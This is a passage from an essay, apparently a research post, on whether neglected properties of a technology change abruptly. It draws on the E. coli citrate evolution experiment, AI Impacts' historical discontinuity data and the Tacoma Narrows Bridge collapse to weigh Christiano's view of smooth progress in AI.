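*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) tested this by inserting an active copy of the transporter gene into bacteria from different generations. The copy raised fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, although this is close to the smallest difference such tests can detect. It raised fitness by 2.4% in a strain almost identical to the one that first evolved the ability. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 strains tested from the generations in between, and in five of those 11 it reduced fitness by more than 20%.

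So a weak version of the ability could have been slightly useful from the beginning. Leon and colleagues argue that it had little chance then because other mutations brought larger benefits. If the odds of carrying one mutation grow by 1% per generation and the odds of carrying a rival grow by 10%, the rival gains on it by a factor of about 5,000 in 100 generations. A weak citrate user would almost certainly have disappeared before it acquired the mutations that made the ability powerful. In some lineages, the first step toward the ability later became harmful. The ability survived only in a lineage where that step was still useful when competition from other beneficial mutations had slowed.

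Even then, the ability to use citrate didn't spread immediately. The lineage that gave rise to the citrate users made up less than about 5% of the population until generation 32,500, and took over only after it had become better at using citrate. The ability therefore spread fastest when it had become most valuable, which fits Christiano's account of how human culture took off. This timing also means that the ability wasn't an untargeted property during its most abrupt change.

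How long such a leap takes also depends on the environment. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reports that other scientists obtained citrate-using bacteria sooner after changing some of the experiment's conditions. Under Lenski's original conditions, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by generation 75,000.

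## Optimized and neglected measures in the history of technology

Historical records allow a partial test of Christiano's claim about neglected features of technology, because people have noted the speed, size and power of their machines for centuries. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected such records to find out how common sudden jumps are and whether AI is likely to produce one.

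### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the years of earlier progress that it equals, minus the years that actually passed:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value)

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a good example. They work only below a certain temperature, and physicists want that temperature to be as high as possible. The first one, found in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, so it had risen by about 0.41 a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, this counts as a jump of 140 years:

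(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140

AI Impacts reports jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend.

A jump measured in years of earlier progress looks bigger when that progress was slow. After the discovery, the record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year. At that pace, the same 58 kelvin would have been a jump of only nine years, too small to report. This matters for Christiano's rule because a measure that people ignore will often have improved slowly, so any later jump in it will look very large. The superconductor record was abrupt by either standard, though, since at least 79% of its rise between 1911 and 1988 came in the last tenth of that period.

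### Ten large jumps and 53 others

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly, some from questions on social media and some from searching for abrupt graphs online. Discover reported that the group also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Because they were looking for jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

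They found ten events that caused a large, robust jump in at least one trend, and 53 that caused smaller or less clear ones. Twelve of the 38 trends contained a large, robust jump.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous known record was about one mile, so this was a jump of 227 years of progress.

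Other jumps depend heavily on the choice of metric or trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend.

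Several well-known advances caused no jump of even ten years' progress in the trends AI Impacts examined. US deaths from syphilis were already falling when penicillin arrived. The energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of communication cables and the playing strength of chess programs all rose fairly smoothly.

### Whether people were working on the measures that jumped

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them. The investigation's closest substitute is a distinction between features, which are desirable but not the main point of an activity, and measures of performance, which come close to its purpose. The size of a ship is a feature, and the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a measure of performance. The counts are:

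| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with any jump | Trends with a large jump | Total jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 | 73 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

This seems to support Christiano, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts alone. Four closely related trends in the height of buildings and other structures had five to eight jumps each, often caused by the same pyramids or towers. The count of zero large jumps in performance evidently excludes two early cotton gins that looked more than a thousand years ahead of their time, because the researchers suspected gaps in their data. Grace also notes that features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find.

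More importantly, a feature can still be a target. Particle energy is a means to an end, but physicists build accelerators largely to raise it. A better test is whether people were already trying to improve the measure before it jumped. AI Impacts didn't sort its ten large events this way, so the last column here is our own judgment, based mainly on Grace's descriptions:

| Event | Measure that jumped | Years of progress | Already a goal? |
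|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Little sign of it |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Yes |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 | Partly |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Yes |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | No, a by-product of range |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Yes |
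| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 | Partly |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Partly |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature | 140 | Yes |

Someone else might classify two or three of these differently. The *Great Eastern* counts as "partly" because shipbuilders wanted larger ships but had no demand for one that large. Still, working to improve a measure evidently doesn't guarantee that it will improve smoothly, since at least half of the jumps were in measures that people were already working to improve, and only two were clearly in measures that they weren't.

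We can't tell from these events whether neglected measures jump more often, because AI Impacts mostly left such measures out. It excluded "metrics very far from anyone's concern", such as the number of live fish in Times Square, since it expected them to contain many uninteresting jumps. It also says that the number of marshmallow unicorns might soar if one rich person took an interest, but wouldn't have jumped if anybody had already cared about it. AI Impacts is assuming Christiano's rule here and gives no data to support it.

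Two of the jumps came from thresholds. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liners. With missiles, the physics made a jump almost unavoidable. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it needs a certain speed to reach a certain distance. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its average speed over the ground at the best launch angle is:

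speed = √(gR / 2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the range. For 1,600 miles, this gives about 7,000 knots, about 24 times the speed of the airliner that held the record in 1945. Any missile of this kind that crossed the ocean was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this, so even a very abrupt change in a valued measure need not be surprising.

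### Why effort might smooth progress

Christiano expected smooth progress on measures people value because people make easy improvements as soon as they find them. Competition should strengthen this effect, since many people are looking for improvements at once.

AI Impacts illustrates a related point with guns. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that could fire them at 500 would be a hundred times as useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make it. If an ordinary gun costs 1 and is worth 2, and the fast one costs 90 and is worth 200, value per unit of cost rises only from 2 to about 2.2, while bullet speed jumps fivefold.

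If this argument is right, value after costs should improve smoothly, but the technical measure that manufacturers are working on need not. Bullet speed jumps because manufacturers put so much effort into it. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause explosions, although the cost estimates are poor. In AI, economic value per dollar could likewise grow steadily while a particular skill jumps, even if developers are training for that skill.

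Competition also can't exploit an improvement that nobody knows about. Physicists thought the leading theory of superconductors ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Many people wanted a higher temperature, but few were studying ceramics. Two researchers made the breakthrough by switching to them from the usual metal alloys. After the early ceramic discoveries, progress at ordinary pressure nearly stopped. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record then stood at −220 °F (about 133 kelvin) for more than 30 years.

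Sometimes people know what to do but can't do it in small steps. An Atlantic telegraph cable, for example, is useless until it reaches the other side. After the first one failed within weeks, the second took another eight years, mostly because its main promoter, Cyrus Field, struggled to raise the money. A chess programmer, by contrast, can release a slightly better program every year. These small improvements may explain why chess ratings rose smoothly just as well as competition does, and the historical data can't separate the two explanations.

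### The width of the first aeroplane

A new technology can also produce a jump by creating something that had never existed, which AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first aeroplane didn't fly very fast, far or high, but it was already 40 feet wide. Nobody had first built flying machines only slightly larger than an albatross. The investigation excludes such cases because its formula requires earlier progress for comparison.

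Some people argue that AI could start at a high level in a more important way. If the first AGI is unlike anything before it, some consequential ability might go from nothing to a great deal at once.

AI Impacts replies that people would already have been pursuing an important ability by other means. A new trait that transformed the economy would show up as a jump in a broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and large jumps in such measures are rare. AI Impacts thinks this is why the traits that come to mind as starting high, like the width of an aeroplane, tend to be unimportant.

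The reply is convincing for things that people want, but less so for harms. People make steady progress towards profit because they seek it. Since nobody seeks new ways for a machine to fail, an important new kind of failure could be absent from everyone's records until it happens.

### The bridge that twisted

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed in a way its designers hadn't considered, while bridges were improving in the ways they cared about. From 1909, American engineers used deflection theory to design suspension bridges. The theory held that the weight of the deck and cables provided much of the necessary stiffness, so bridges could use less steel, which made them cheaper and, to many people, more beautiful. The George Washington Bridge was designed this way. Its span was almost double that of its largest predecessor, and its more flexible stiffening saved nearly $10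 million, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge*.

According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, Leon Moisseiff, a leading advocate of the theory, redesigned the Tacoma bridge with girders 8 feet deep instead of a supporting truss 25 feet deep. He promised to cut the cost from $11 million to $7 million. The main span was 72 times as long as the bridge was wide, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge. The deck was also extremely light, weighing less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, according to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*.

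According to STRUCTURE magazine, engineers designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge for winds of 120 miles per hour. It opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. The deck had been moving up and down since construction, and it was still doing so early that morning. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) recount in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* that the motion suddenly changed to twisting a few minutes after ten o'clock. The first 600 feet of roadway fell about an hour later.

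A simplified equation from MIT OpenCourseWare shows why such a change can be abrupt:

x″ + (b − a)x′ + ω²x = 0

Here x is the angle of twist, x′ is how fast it is changing, and x″ is its acceleration. The constant ω sets the rhythm of the motion. The bridge's own damping, b, removes energy from the motion, while the wind adds energy at a rate a that rises with wind speed. The size of the swings changes in proportion to:

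e^((a − b)t/2)

If b is larger than a by 0.02 per second, the swings shrink to about a four-hundredth of their size in ten minutes. If a is larger by the same amount, they grow about 400-fold in that time, unless something limits them or the bridge breaks. A small increase in wind speed can therefore cause a stable bridge to collapse.

The bridge's margin of safety may not have changed abruptly. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* cites a rule that critical wind speed is proportional to a bridge's width.

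By that rule alone, the 90-foot-wide Golden Gate Bridge could withstand winds 2.3 times as fast as the 39-foot-wide Tacoma bridge could, and *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013) attributes even more of the Golden Gate's stability to its stiffer girder. As designers made decks narrower and lighter, the safety margin against wind probably shrank from one bridge to the next. Nobody was measuring it, so people noticed the decline only when the margin was gone.

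Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker drew a general lesson from failures like this in 1977, after studying 143 structural accidents. As Brady quotes them, a factor in early examples of a design "was of secondary importance with regard to stability or strength", but became primary as later examples grew larger, and led to failure. Suppose one load on a bridge grows in proportion to the span and another in proportion to its cube. If the second load is 1% of the first at 100 feet, the two are equal at 1,000 feet.

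Engineering sources support much of this account of Tacoma. The 1941 federal investigation blamed the bridge's excessive flexibility and found that engineers poorly understood the effects of wind. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* describes the wind-tunnel tests that followed and the deeper, wider truss of the 1950 replacement. Experts still disagree about why the motion changed to twisting, and some point to a cable band that slipped on the morning of the collapse.

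However, increasing scale isn't quite the right explanation, because Tacoma had only the third-longest suspension span in the world and differed from the two longer ones mainly in being narrower and lighter. Engineers had also seen the danger before. WSDOT quotes J. K. Finch, an engineering professor who reviewed earlier wind failures in 1941 and concluded that engineers "had simply forgotten" them. Wind had destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889. One was the Wheeling bridge, which *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (2015) describes as twisting in a storm before it fell in 1854. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) also lists the Wheeling bridge, as a 70-year jump in span.

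John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, deliberately guarded against wind. Later engineers neglected stability as their attention moved to cost and appearance. There were warnings before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, including movement in the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge. The case is good evidence that progress on valued measures can conceal a growing danger. It is weaker evidence that neglected properties change abruptly, because the collapse was sudden but the loss of stability behind it was probably gradual.

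### What gets into the record

People record valued measures, such as span and speed, whether or not they change abruptly, but they mostly record neglected properties after those properties have caused trouble. Engineers have studied the twisting of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge for more than 80 years, but they pay less attention to a bridge whose stability declined slightly and harmlessly. Suppose 1,000 neglected properties change during a century, 990 of them gradually and ten abruptly enough to cause a disaster. If historians write only about disasters, every neglected property in their books will have changed abruptly.

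The famous collapses also aren't typical of bridge failures. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a study in which 53% of failures had hydraulic causes, such as flooding and scour, the erosion of the ground around a bridge's foundations. Engineers have long known that scour is dangerous. Many bridges therefore fail because of familiar problems rather than a forgotten factor that suddenly became important.

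It is also easy to fit a pattern to the cases afterwards. Sibly and Walker noticed that major failures of this kind had occurred about every 30 years, though they offered the timing only as a point for discussion. In the 1990s the engineer Henry Petroski suggested that the next might come around 2000, and that cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang directly from towers, were most likely to fail. None collapsed, but in American Scientist (2004) he argued that two footbridges in London and Paris, which had swayed alarmingly under pedestrians, fulfilled the prediction instead.

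A fairer test would choose the neglected properties before looking at how they changed. Old drawings show the width, depth and weight of bridges that stood as well as those that fell, so researchers could compare the jumps in these properties with the jumps in span for every record-breaking bridge. AI Impacts examined only span, partly because someone had suggested that it had grown discontinuously.
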